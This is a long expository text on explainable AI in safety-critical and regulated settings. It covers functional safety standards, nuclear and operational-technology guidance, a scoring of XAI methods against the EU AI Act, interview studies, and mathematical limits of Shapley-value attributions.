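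Functional safety is the part of a system's safety that depends on its controls responding correctly. A safety function is one such response, for example "close the inlet valve when the pressure in the tank exceeds 8 bar". Engineers work out how much each function must reduce risk, then assign it a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The general international standard, IEC 61508, sets a range of failure rates for each level.

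| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for functions needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed more often |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

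Engineers can estimate these failure rates for hardware because valves and relays wear out fairly predictably. Software instead fails whenever a particular input triggers a design mistake, and it will fail again on the same input. IEC 61508 therefore sets requirements for how software is developed. Engineers write down what the software must do, design it to match, and verify each step, using stricter techniques at higher safety integrity levels.

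This works well for the valve. "Above 8 bar, close within two seconds" is a complete specification, and a tester can check the software at 7.9 and 8.1 bar. For the camera network, "stop when a person enters the area" states the goal, but nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a person. The developer supplies thousands of example images instead, so an assessor has no specification to compare the network with.

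A measured error rate only partly fills the gap, because the misses would not be random. A network that missed one person in 500 during tests might seem to meet SIL 2 for an area that people rarely enter. The same network might consistently overlook a worker crouching in dark overalls, which would leave that worker with almost no protection from the safety function.

Long trials are more practical for machinery than for railways, at least at the lower safety integrity levels (SILs). To be 95% confident of fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper limit of SIL 2, a manufacturer would need about 3 million hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 robots could reach that in 125 days of continuous running. The result would hold only for similar workplaces and the same version of the network, so the manufacturer would have to repeat the trial after retraining.

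IEC 61508 does not require an explanation of a model's output. Like the rail standard EN 50128, its 2010 edition mentions artificial intelligence only as a way to correct faults, and it recommends against that use at SIL 2 and above. A separate explanation requirement is largely unnecessary because the standard assumes that people can understand software from its specification, design and code. A short rule list meets that assumption much better than a neural network whose output is explained with a heat map.

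Standards bodies have started to publish guidance on AI and functional safety. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help engineers develop safety functions. It treats transparency and explainability as one property among several that affect risk. Because it is a technical report, it contains information but no requirements, so a manufacturer can't claim to comply with it.

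The planned ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to go further. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* is to contain requirements. The standards committee registered it as a new project in May 2024, and it was still in development in January 2025. The proposal for Part 2 describes guidance on methods and architectures, including conventional safety functions around AI. Part 3 is to give examples. Part 1 is the most important for explanations, because it could set out when a safety function needs an explanation and how assessors should judge it.

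### Nuclear plants and operational technology

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) sets out principles shared by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, who stress that these are neither requirements nor guidance. It also describes what operators lose when a neural network replaces conventional logic. Reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits in their plant and readily notice when one behaves wrongly. They can also compare an instrument with its neighbours. With a black-box model, they have little information about how the output follows from the inputs.

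The regulators expect operators either to second-guess everything the system does or to come to trust it completely because it usually works. In the second case, they are no longer an effective backup. The regulators suggest showing the system's uncertainty and sounding an alarm when its performance becomes questionable. Both measures tell operators when to doubt an output without explaining how the model produced it.

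CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC also say engineers cannot yet calculate an AI component's probability of failure. If they are right, nobody can place such a component in the SIL table with confidence. They think testing alone cannot give significant assurance, because most AI systems have far too many internal states. They prefer to rely on the surrounding design, and recommend splitting AI into small modules with defined functions so that engineers can trace a fault to its source. This gives investigators some of the information an explanation would provide, without a post-hoc method.

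The usefulness of an explanation also depends on how much time people have to check the AI's output. Engineers can check an AI-assisted design for a safety system before anyone builds it, but people may not be able to check an AI's adjustments to a reactor's protection system in time. A report from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency found explainability alone insufficient for uses with higher safety consequences, according to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*.

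Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes, such as those in a water treatment plant or power grid. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies in seven countries. The agencies list lack of explainability as a risk because it makes errors harder to diagnose and slows a plant's recovery. They advise operators to request clear documentation of how an AI system reaches its decisions and to explore interpretable models where possible.

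But the agencies call it "an open question" whether XAI techniques would be adequate for OT, so an operator who follows their advice may receive an explanation that the agencies can't vouch for. Their other recommendations are easier to carry out. They recommend that staff learn to check AI outputs against other sensors or their own senses, and that plants log inputs and outputs and set thresholds for returning to non-AI control. They also advise that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

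CISA and its partners want operators to know how false alarms compare with the base rate of real faults. Suppose a monitoring system checks a generator every day, and a fault is developing on 1% of days. If the system detects 95% of those faults and gives a false alarm on 5% of the other days, only about one alarm in six is real. Knowing this helps the operator judge how seriously to take a typical alarm. A SHAP chart could show which sensor triggered today's alarm, but not that most alarms are false.

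The guidance adds no legal duties, and the machinery amendments leave the AI Act's duties for power-grid controllers as they were.

### Conventional safety systems around a learned component

Engineers usually avoid making safety depend on the learned component. They can let it act within limits that a conventional system enforces, or use it to advise a person who makes the decision.

In a chemical reactor, for example, a neural network might choose the temperature that should give the highest yield. A conventional controller rejects any value outside 60 to 80 °C, and a separate device with its own sensor cuts the heating at 95 °C. If every temperature in the permitted range is safe, an assessor does not need to know why the network chose 74 °C. The safety case depends on the controller and the cut-off, both of which engineers can specify and verify under IEC 61508. An explanation might still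 help the plant's chemists, but it no longer serves as safety evidence.

The argument fails if the limits do not cover every hazard. For example, 78 °C might be safe at full cooling flow but dangerous at half flow. The engineers would then need a limit that accounts for both temperature and flow, and they can set one only if they know the combination is dangerous. An explanation of the network's choices might show that it favours high temperatures when cooling is weak, but a search of the plant's records could show this too.

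A learned component can also reduce the margin of safety without breaking a limit. Suppose the cut-off fails once in 1,000 demands and the reactor overheats once in ten years. On average, the cut-off would fail to stop an overheating once in 10,000 years. If the network's choices cause the reactor to overheat once a year, that interval falls to 1,000 years, although the cut-off is as reliable as before. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC describe a similar case in which AI recommends less maintenance on a nuclear plant's turbine. The turbine might then shut down unexpectedly more often, and each shutdown could trigger a reactor shutdown and put more demand on the safety systems. Operators can detect this by counting shutdowns, but to correct it they may need to know which data led the AI to recommend less maintenance.

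Limits are of little help when the learned component has to detect the danger. There is no equivalent of a temperature cut-off for a neural network that misses a worker in a camera image. A conventional laser scanner could stop the robot whenever anything enters its path, but if the scanner is reliable enough for that, the network is needed only for convenience, such as telling a person from a trolley so that the robot stops less often. Where no conventional sensor can do the job, the safety case has to rely on the network, and all the difficulties with specification and testing apply again.

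If the component only gives advice, the operator becomes the person who needs an explanation. When the monitoring system recommends replacing a generator bearing, for example, someone has to decide whether to stop the generator. An explanation that points to rising vibration is useful because a technician can measure the vibration. If the explanation is unfaithful, the result may be only a wasted visit, provided the technician does take the measurement. An operator who approves every recommendation without checking adds no protection, and a persuasive explanation could make that habit worse.

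Explanations also accompany only the outputs the system produces. If the monitoring system misses a failing bearing, the operator receives no alarm to question. Operators therefore need another way to catch missed faults, such as regular inspections or a vibration alarm with a fixed threshold.

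## Expert judgements of how well explanation methods fit the law

The AI Act and the sector rules seldom name an explanation method, so companies have to judge which methods would meet their duties. To help, researchers have compared the legal texts with what is known about each method and interviewed people who build or certify AI systems. Experts can judge what a duty requires and which kind of explanation might satisfy it, but measurement is needed to establish that a particular heat map is faithful or that it helps a radiologist.

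### Scoring ten methods against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues made the most systematic comparison, scoring ten XAI methods against Articles 11, 13, 14 and 86. They collected 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods and kept those that at least ten surveys cited. They considered only post-hoc methods that work with any type of model. This excluded Grad-CAM, which needs access to a network's layers, and interpretable models that make the predictions themselves. The maker of the X-ray model therefore can't use the ranking to compare its heat map with the readable model that Rudin would recommend.

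The list includes SHAP, LIME, Anchors and surrogate decision trees. It also includes RuleFit, which combines many short rules, and RuleSHAP, a variant guided by SHAP values. Partial dependence plots (PDP) show how the average output changes with one input, and ICE plots show this for each case separately. DiCE generates several counterfactuals for one case. CEM searches for the features whose presence or absence is just enough to produce the output.

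Sovrano and colleagues rated each of the ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, where 1 means the method lacks the property entirely. They asked ChatGPT for initial ratings, checked these against the literature, and changed all of them. They rated the methods relative to each other, for example placing SHAP above LIME on faithfulness, so the ratings are meaningful only among these ten. They did not run the methods on a model or report how often they disagreed with one another.

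A legal expert on the team then worked out what the Act requires of an explanation, and the team expressed those requirements in terms of the same seven properties.

| Property | Meaning | Article 86 | Articles 13–14 | Article 11 and Annex IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false positives | Names only inputs that influenced the output | Mandatory | Preferable | Mandatory |
| No false negatives | Leaves out only irrelevant inputs | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
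| Completeness | Covers the model's full rationale | Not required | Required to a reasonable degree | Mandatory |
| Stability | Similar cases get similar explanations | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Adversarial robustness | Hard to manipulate | Partly required | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Sparsity | Uses few features or short rules | Mandatory | Not required | Not required |
| Level of detail | Fine-grained | Not required | Not required | Mandatory |

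This translation is an interpretation, because Article 86 requires "clear and meaningful" explanations but mentions none of these properties. It is reasonable to infer from "clear" that an explanation should be short, but a court might not agree that stability is mandatory.

The formula works in two steps. The first groups the properties into faithfulness (the first three rows), robustness (the next two) and complexity (the last two), and averages the ratings within each group:

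$$w_p(a,r) = \frac{\sum_{s} \lambda_s \,\mathrm{Score}(a,s)}{\sum_{s} \lambda_s}$$

Here $a$ is the method, $r$ is the legal provision, $p$ is the group and $s$ is a property in that group. $\mathrm{Score}(a,s)$ is the rating divided by 5. The legal weight $\lambda_s$ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for one that is partly required. The second step takes the unweighted average of the scores for the groups that the provision covers, which gives a score between 0 and 1.

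Before scoring methods against a legal provision, Sovrano and colleagues exclude those that do not explain what the provision covers. Article 86 concerns individual decisions, so they exclude PDP, which describes a model in general. Annex IV concerns the system as a whole, so they exclude LIME, Anchors, CEM and DiCE, which explain single cases.

SHAP has ratings of 5 and 5 for the two faithfulness properties that Article 86 requires, 4 and 4 for robustness, and 3 for sparsity. Its group scores are therefore 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, and its final score is

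$$\frac{1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6}{3} = 0.80$$

Anchors has ratings of 4 and 3 for faithfulness, which average 0.70, and the maximum of 5 for sparsity. For robustness it has a 1 for stability and a 3 for resistance to manipulation. With the legal weights, the robustness score is $(1 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.6)/1.5 = 0.33$. The final score is

$$\frac{0.70 + 0.33 + 1.0}{3} = 0.68$$

Anchors therefore ranks second among the nine remaining methods, although it has the lowest possible rating on a property that the team treats as mandatory. If a hospital used Anchors to explain why its triage software gave a patient low priority, the first run might produce a rule about the patient's pulse and the second a rule about temperature. Both rules could be true of the software, but a patient who received both could reasonably wonder which one mattered.

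Anchors ranks high because the scores are averaged. Its very short rules get full marks for sparsity, which offsets its failure on stability. Legal duties don't usually allow this kind of offsetting. For example, a provider can't make up for missing instructions by keeping better logs. Dividing the ratings by 5 makes this worse, because a method that lacks a property altogether still scores 0.2 for it.

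A minimum score would prevent the offsetting. Sovrano and colleagues already apply a pass-or-fail rule when they remove methods that explain the wrong thing, and could extend it to mandatory properties. The table shows the results of their formula for all nine methods and adds a hypothetical rule that a method must score at least 3 on each mandatory property.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Sparsity | Article 86 score | At least 3 on every mandatory property? |
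|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 | No |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 | Yes |
| CEM | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 | No |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 | No |
| ICE | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.57 | No |
| RuleFit | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.53 | No |
| Surrogate decision tree | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.46 | No |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | No |

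Only SHAP and RuleSHAP would pass. If the minimum were 4, no method would, because SHAP has only a 3 for sparsity. The rule would also exclude DiCE, because it can return different counterfactuals on different runs. Yet counterfactuals are the one kind of explanation that the Court of Justice has come close to endorsing under the GDPR. Each counterfactual may still be correct, which is a reason to doubt that stability should be mandatory for every kind of explanation. Because the ratings are relative, a regulator could not use a 3 as an actual pass mark. It would need a measured property, such as the share of repeated runs that give the same explanation.

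The ranking is also sensitive to small changes in the ratings. Three methods tie for third place, 0.01 behind Anchors. When Sovrano and colleagues changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, the order of the methods stayed the same, but they did not vary the ratings, which are less certain. If SHAP had a 3 instead of a 5 for each faithfulness property, its score would fall to 0.67 and Anchors would come first. The team gives SHAP a 5 only for exact values and notes that the common approximations can be less faithful. Mathematical results on attribution give further reasons to doubt the rating.

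SHAP also scores highest for the other provisions, with 0.84 for Articles 13 and 14 and 0.76 for Article 11 and Annex IV. RuleSHAP and PDP come second and third for both groups. For the technical file, Sovrano and colleagues suggest using SHAP or RuleSHAP as the main evidence and condensing the results into a decision tree or a set of rules. That would make the file easier to read, but the tree would approximate results that are already approximations, and the team gives surrogate trees a 2 for avoiding false positives and a 1 for stability. An assessor who read only the tree might learn less about the model than they would from the SHAP values.

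Sovrano and colleagues describe the scores as indicators for choosing promising methods, not as proof of legal compliance. The scores suit that purpose reasonably well. A developer could use them to rule out LIME for an Article 86 explanation, since it comes last and has low ratings on most of the properties that matter. But the difference of 0.01 between Anchors and CEM is too small to justify choosing one over the other.

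### Where legal analyses agree on the usefulness of XAI

Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, started from a single product rather than a list of methods. The product is software that helps hospital staff decide which patients can leave a full intensive care unit. Its neural network predicts each patient's remaining length of stay and risks of death and readmission, and the clinician makes the decision. The five-person team included two people from the company developing the software and two AI Act specialists. They held workshops and interviews with clinicians, followed one on a round of the unit, and compared what the users needed with what the Act requires.

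They first had to classify the software. They found it unclear whether it is a medical device, but concluded that device law would not require an outside assessment. Another lawyer might disagree, because device law puts software that informs treatment decisions in at least class IIa, which requires one. They treated the software as high-risk under Annex III because it helps to determine who is eligible for a healthcare service. The exemption for preparatory tasks did not apply, since the software profiles patients. Patients' right to an explanation under Article 86 depends on this Annex III classification.

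For each prediction, a clinician would see a SHAP heat map of the five most influential inputs over about 14 hours. The colours show whether a reading, such as a heart rate, lengthened or shortened the predicted stay. Hummel and colleagues connect this display to three of the provider's duties. The display could reduce the risk that clinicians follow the software uncritically (Article 9, on risk management), help them interpret its output (Article 13), and support human oversight (Article 14). They also expect XAI to supply material for the fundamental rights assessment that a public hospital must carry out under Article 27 before using the system.

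The claim about Article 9 is the weakest of these. A heat map reduces risk only if clinicians who see it become less likely to accept a wrong prediction, and the study reports no test of that. Hummel and colleagues say only that such methods could help. They acknowledge that an explanation can show how a system reached a prediction but not whether the prediction is right, and that explanations can give lay users unjustified trust. They also warn developers against using XAI to make an unsuitable system look acceptable.

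Despite working in very different ways, Hummel and colleagues and Sovrano and colleagues agree that XAI can contribute to compliance with Articles 13 and 14 but cannot achieve it without other measures, such as risk management and data governance. The wording of the two articles already points to this modest conclusion. The agreement doesn't extend to which method to use. Hummel and colleagues chose SHAP for their example but also considered LIME and saliency maps suitable candidates, and they recommend measuring faithfulness and sensitivity before choosing.

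Legal duties outside the AI Act require explanations to have other properties. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, examined European law on fiduciary duties, data protection, product safety and liability. They concluded that the required properties differ by field and that current methods do not fully meet any field's requirements. The main shortcomings are in correctness, their term for faithfulness, and in confidence estimates. A judge or a safety engineer could use a confidence estimate to decide how far to trust the explanation itself, but a standard SHAP chart does not include one.

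That conclusion can be true even though SHAP received top ratings for faithfulness. SHAP may be the most faithful of ten popular methods and still not be faithful enough for a court deciding who pays for an injury. A company that reads only the ranking could easily miss this.

Some legal duties require more than any explanation method can provide. In *How should an explanation be?*, Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé (2025) distinguish an explanation, which describes how the system reached a decision, from a justification, which shows that the decision was lawful and fair. SHAP values might reveal that a patient's age lowered their place in an emergency queue. The hospital would still have to show that it was allowed to use age in this way, which no analysis of the model could settle. A Dutch court applied a similar standard in 2020 when it ruled against SyRI, a government system that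 scored people for their risk of welfare and tax fraud. The state had disclosed too little for people to understand the decisions or to be convinced that they were lawful.

Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues also list as a technical property whether explanations are equally faithful for different groups of people. Sovrano and colleagues do not rate this separately in their scoring study, but treat fairness as part of faithfulness. Their scores would therefore not show whether a method's explanations were accurate for men but misleading for women, which a hospital would want to know before giving the explanations to patients.

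Legal scholars disagree about how far the duty to explain extends. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues argue that the AI Act creates a "quasi-general obligation" to make AI systems interpretable and explainable. They rely partly on Article 4, which requires providers and deployers to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) called it a "persistent myth" that EU law requires all AI decisions to be explainable. The older position fits the final text better. A hospital can teach its radiologists how often a model errs, and on which films, without any XAI method, so a duty to train staff does not imply a duty to build explainable systems.

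The 2022 paper also called for lawmakers to clarify whether explainability would be a separate duty for high-risk systems or just part of transparency. The final Act includes a separate right to explanation in Article 86 and a qualified explainability duty in the transparency rules of Article 13.

In *Explainability in AI Policies*, Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) reviewed official documents from the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom published since 2018. They found that most used coarse notions of explanation and did not specify who needs one or for what purpose. The documents left much to providers' discretion, and Nannini and colleagues expected providers with little interest in explainability to choose whatever was easiest to implement. They held researchers partly responsible, because the field had not agreed on what counts as a valid explanation. Standards bodies were also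 poorly coordinated. Within the engineering association IEEE, one group was writing a guide to XAI and another a standard for it, and the guide had missed its 2022 release date.

Lawmakers and courts have since added rights and duties, including through the AI Act and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a Colorado statute will also require explanations of consequential decisions from January 2027, although the United States still has no general right to an explanation. The criticism about vague criteria still applies to the EU, which has no agreed metric for explanations.

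### What engineers and certification experts report

Shah, Hussein and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement*, interviewed ten engineers from regulated industries, including aerospace, cars, medical devices and energy. All worked in requirements engineering, defining what a system must do. The study concerns AI tools that turn written requirements into design diagrams, not AI inside the finished product. Seven used such tools and three had stopped. The researchers recruited the engineers through LinkedIn and asked which tools they used, what problems unexplained outputs caused, how they coped, and what features they wanted.

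Nine of the ten complained that the outputs were not transparent. Because the tools gave no reasons, teams compared each diagram with the original requirements by hand, and some added formal review meetings. One engineer said a design phase planned for two weeks took almost six. Another, who works on medical devices, described a tool that had assumed a default waiting time before a device escalated an alert. An engineer in the energy sector said the team did not show the diagrams to external stakeholders because it couldn't explain them properly. Teams often could not defend such diagrams in review meetings or audits.

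They most wanted source tracing, which links each element of a diagram to the sentence in the requirements that led to it. This is closer to a citation than to feature attribution. Safety standards such as ISO 26262 for cars already require this kind of tracing. An engineer could check a link by reading the sentence, but would need to run experiments on the model to check a SHAP value.

Shah and colleagues attribute the delays and costs mainly to the lack of explanations, but many of the complaints are about plain errors. Tools left out fail-safes, and one treated a load balancer in a power grid as the network device of the same name. Explanations might have helped engineers find these mistakes sooner, but a more accurate tool would have avoided them. The interviews can't separate the effect of missing explanations from the effect of errors, because nobody compared tools with and without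 explanations. They are good evidence that engineers in these industries want traceability, but much weaker evidence that explanations would save time.

For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts in XAI and certification between January and March 2024. They found the experts through their own professional networks in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and asked them how they used XAI, what problems it raised in certification, and how they expected the field to develop.

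All 15 considered explainability important, but most said that developers had not made it part of their standard process, partly because clients did not value it enough to pay for it. Those who used XAI often picked SHAP because it is free and easy to run, even though they doubted its reliability, so its popularity is not necessarily a sign of quality.

The experts' best experiences were with debugging, where XAI had helped them find errors in models, check whether a model's behaviour was plausible, and understand their data. Their worst experiences were with end users, where projects failed because the intended audience could not understand the explanations or had no time for them. Some methods also gave results that nobody could reproduce. Many experts criticised the idea that explanations build trust, since users who don't understand the model usually don't understand the explanation method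 either. Three participants said researchers tend to assume that people always want a complete explanation, while doctors, for example, want one only in particular cases.

The experts disagreed about the role of XAI in certification. Some expected it to have little influence, either because certification would rely on performance thresholds or because explanations of complex systems can't be robust or comprehensive enough. Others, often people who had used XAI successfully, argued that a tool that finds defects early belongs in certification even without a score for its quality. They saw it as a small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. Neither group expected XAI to be sufficient by itself. Fresz and colleagues doubt that further interviews would change these findings, but they drew the sample from their own contacts, who may agree with each other more than the profession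 as a whole does.

The experts also called repeatedly for clear requirements, such as specific metrics, so that companies would know how to comply with the AI Act. Yet almost all of them believed that explainability cannot truly be measured, or only through studies with users. Two doubted that technical standards bodies should decide how much explanation people are owed, which they saw as a social and political matter. Instead of relying on an overall explainability score, standards could cover narrower properties that engineers can test. For instance, a standard could require an explanation method to reveal a hospital marker when the tester has deliberately trained the network to depend on it.

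Two of the certification experts raised a problem that the scoring studies do not address. Certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence has the form a standard requires and assume that the evidence is correct. Manufacturers can submit false evidence about conventional products too, but they would normally know it was false. With XAI, the method itself can produce a misleading explanation, which a manufacturer may then submit in good faith. Fresz and colleagues see two possible solutions. Manufacturers could guarantee that their explanations are correct, which they can hardly do with current methods, or certifiers could examine how each explanation was generated, which would require XAI expertise that many of them lack.

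## Mathematical results on attribution and causation

Certifiers who examine a feature attribution need to know what it measures. A large attribution for an input could mean that the model used the input, that the input is correlated with the output, or that changing something in the world would change the result. One of these can be true without the others, even for a model with only two inputs.

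### Two sensors and a faulty valve

Suppose two pressure sensors in a plant always agree, and each reads 0 (normal) half of the time and 1 (high) the other half. A warning model copies the reading of sensor 2 and ignores sensor 1. When both sensors read 1, the model's output is 1, which is 0.5 above its average. Shapley values divide this difference of 0.5 between the sensors. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses an example of this kind to show that the division depends on how the software fills in a reading it treats as unknown.

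Conditional Shapley values fill the gap with readings that occur together with the known one. If sensor 1 reads 1, sensor 2 must read 1 too, so the expected output is 1. With $f(S)$ for the expected output when only the sensors in $S$ are known,

$$f(\varnothing)=0.5,\quad f(\{1\})=1,\quad f(\{2\})=1,\quad f(\{1,2\})=1$$

Whichever sensor comes first raises the output from 0.5 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in one of the two possible orders, so

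$$\phi_1=\phi_2=\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.25$$

Marginal Shapley values set the inputs independently. They draw the unknown reading from all the records, whatever the known sensor reads. Knowing sensor 1 then reveals nothing about the output, so $f(\{1\})$ falls to 0.5 and the other three figures stay the same:

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(0.5-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-0.5)=0.5$$

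The marginal values correctly show what the model used. The conditional values reflect which readings predict the model's output, so sensor 1 gets credit although the model ignores it. They would be the same for a model that copied sensor 1 or averaged the two sensors, because all three models give identical outputs on every reading in the records. If sensor 2 sticks at 0, the model will miss every rise in pressure, and the engineers could not have learned from the conditional values that the model depended entirely on that sensor. Even if the sensors agreed only 90% of the time, the unused sensor would still get a conditional value of 0.20.

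Janzing and colleagues therefore prefer marginal values for explaining a model. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, reaches the same conclusion and shows where the 0.25 comes from. If one sensor drove the other, the driving sensor should be credited with the whole 0.5. The conditional calculation in effect averages the two possible causal directions, although neither sensor drives the other.

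Marginal values treat inputs as independent, a shortcut that SHAP software commonly uses, so the software queries the model on combinations of inputs that never occur. The copying model behaves predictably when the sensors disagree, but a neural network trained without such disagreements could return almost anything. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both versions and notes that some researchers favor giving inputs credit for indirect influence. Giving this credit is reasonable if an analyst wants to know whether a lending model's inputs act as stand-ins for race.

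Sovrano and colleagues gave exact SHAP values the top rating for identifying only inputs that influenced the output. In this example, that rating is correct for marginal values but not for exact conditional values, because they assign importance to a sensor the model ignores.

Suppose a faulty valve caused the high pressure, so both sensors read 1. Repairing the valve would return both readings and the output to 0. But neither calculation can attribute the output to the valve, because each divides the output only among the model's inputs, and the valve's state is not one of them. Overwriting sensor 2's reading with 0 would also turn off the warning, but the pressure would stay high.

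Recording the valve's state as a third input, which the model ignores, does not solve the problem by itself. In the table, the valve is faulty exactly when the sensors read 1.

| Calculation | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional, valve not recorded | 0.25 | 0.25 | – |
| Marginal, valve not recorded | 0 | 0.50 | – |
| Conditional, valve recorded | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Marginal, valve recorded | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
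| Causal, valve recorded and known to drive both sensors | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last row uses the method from *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), which calculates the model's expected output when someone actively sets the known inputs. The valve gets credit because it affects the output through sensor 2. But an engineer has to specify that the valve drives the sensors, because three identical columns of records fit any causal order.

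An attribution can also highlight an input that is unrelated to the real-world outcome. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so an accurate model uses age to correct for that. LIME, counterfactual explanations and both versions of SHAP can give weight to such an input. They would be right about the model, but a doctor might wrongly conclude that age affects the risk of disease. Entering the wrong age changes the model's score, but the score may stay the same when a patient actually grows older, because blood pressure rises too.

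Haufe and colleagues point out that interpretable models have this problem as well. A reader can see the weight that a short linear formula gives to age, but cannot tell from it whether age matters to the disease. Using readable models, as Rudin recommends, therefore shows what a model computes but not what its inputs mean in the world.

### The impossibility theorems for feature attribution

A person can know that a model used an input without knowing whether a slight change in that input would raise or lower the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of methods, those that are both complete and linear, cannot show this in general. A method is complete if its values add up to the model's output minus the average output over a set of reference cases, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. A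 method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, it gives each input the value it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a reference case to the actual case.

The theorem has two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around its current value, and some reference cases lie outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the model comes from a class flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line segments outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption.

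Suppose a user who sees only the attribution has to tell models whose output rises with the input from models whose output falls. Specificity is the chance of recognising a rising model and sensitivity the chance of recognising a falling one, each taken for the least favourable model of its kind. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

A user who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin would also reach 1.

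A model with one input, temperature, illustrates the proof. At 50 °C it predicts a failure risk of 0.50, and its average prediction over the reference cases is 0.30. Completeness fixes the attribution at the difference, +0.20. Between 45 and 55 °C, one such model's predicted risk could rise and another's could fall, with the rest of each curve chosen so that both average 0.30. Both models then get +0.20, so the user can't tell from the attribution which one they have. The same construction works for any two behaviours and any attribution value. Linearity extends it to models with many inputs, because the proof can use a model that depends on temperature alone.

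Raising an input with a positive attribution therefore does not necessarily raise the output, and an input with zero attribution may still affect it. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values near zero as proof that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. The warning is fair, but the theorem does not strictly cover this case, because a trial either applies a criterion or drops it, and the proof requires an input with more than a few possible values.

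The theorem is a worst-case result. It proves that misleading models exist, but not that training tends to produce them, and it does not apply to linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this limitation with a family of simple curves, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random. Under their conditions, the attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and half of the curves. SHAP also did little better than chance in their tests on trained networks.

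They also show that changing the input and running the model again can avoid the problem. About 20,000 runs would detect a real reaction to a 10-pixel marker on an X-ray more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided the model's output cannot change faster than a known rate. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels varied together, so this method is better for testing a specific suspicion than for a general search.

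The theorem has little direct effect on Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act, which do not require attributions. It matters more for counterfactual information of the kind the Court suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. A lender that reads "income: −0.2" off a SHAP chart and tells an applicant that a higher income would have helped may be giving false information. The lender can find the correct answer for a specific increase by running the model with the higher income.

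### Inputs with a large share and no role in the result

Annex IV of the AI Act requires providers to document the "relevance of the different parameters". *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) uses a logical definition of relevance that can contradict Shapley values. Under this definition, an input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs whose values in the actual case guarantee the output, whatever values the other inputs take.

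An alarm sounds when a motor is running and at least one of three safety guards is open. Suppose the motor is running, all three guards are closed, and the alarm is silent. The closed guards guarantee silence whether or not the motor runs, and every set of these conditions that guarantees silence includes all three closed guards. The running motor is therefore irrelevant to the silence.

Suppose the four inputs are independent and each is equally likely to take either value. The alarm's average output is then $\tfrac12\times\tfrac78=0.4375$. Learning that the motor is running raises the expected output by 0.4375 if no guard is known to be closed, by 0.375 if one is, by 0.25 if two are, and by 0 if all three are. The motor is equally likely to be revealed first, second, third or last, so its Shapley value is the average of these four increases, about 0.27. Each guard's value is about −0.23,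 so the irrelevant motor has the longest bar on the chart.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* reports a decision tree with the same defect, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for any number of yes-or-no inputs. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds cases in which a relevant input has a Shapley value of zero. These results concern exact Shapley values, so better approximations would not fix these problems.

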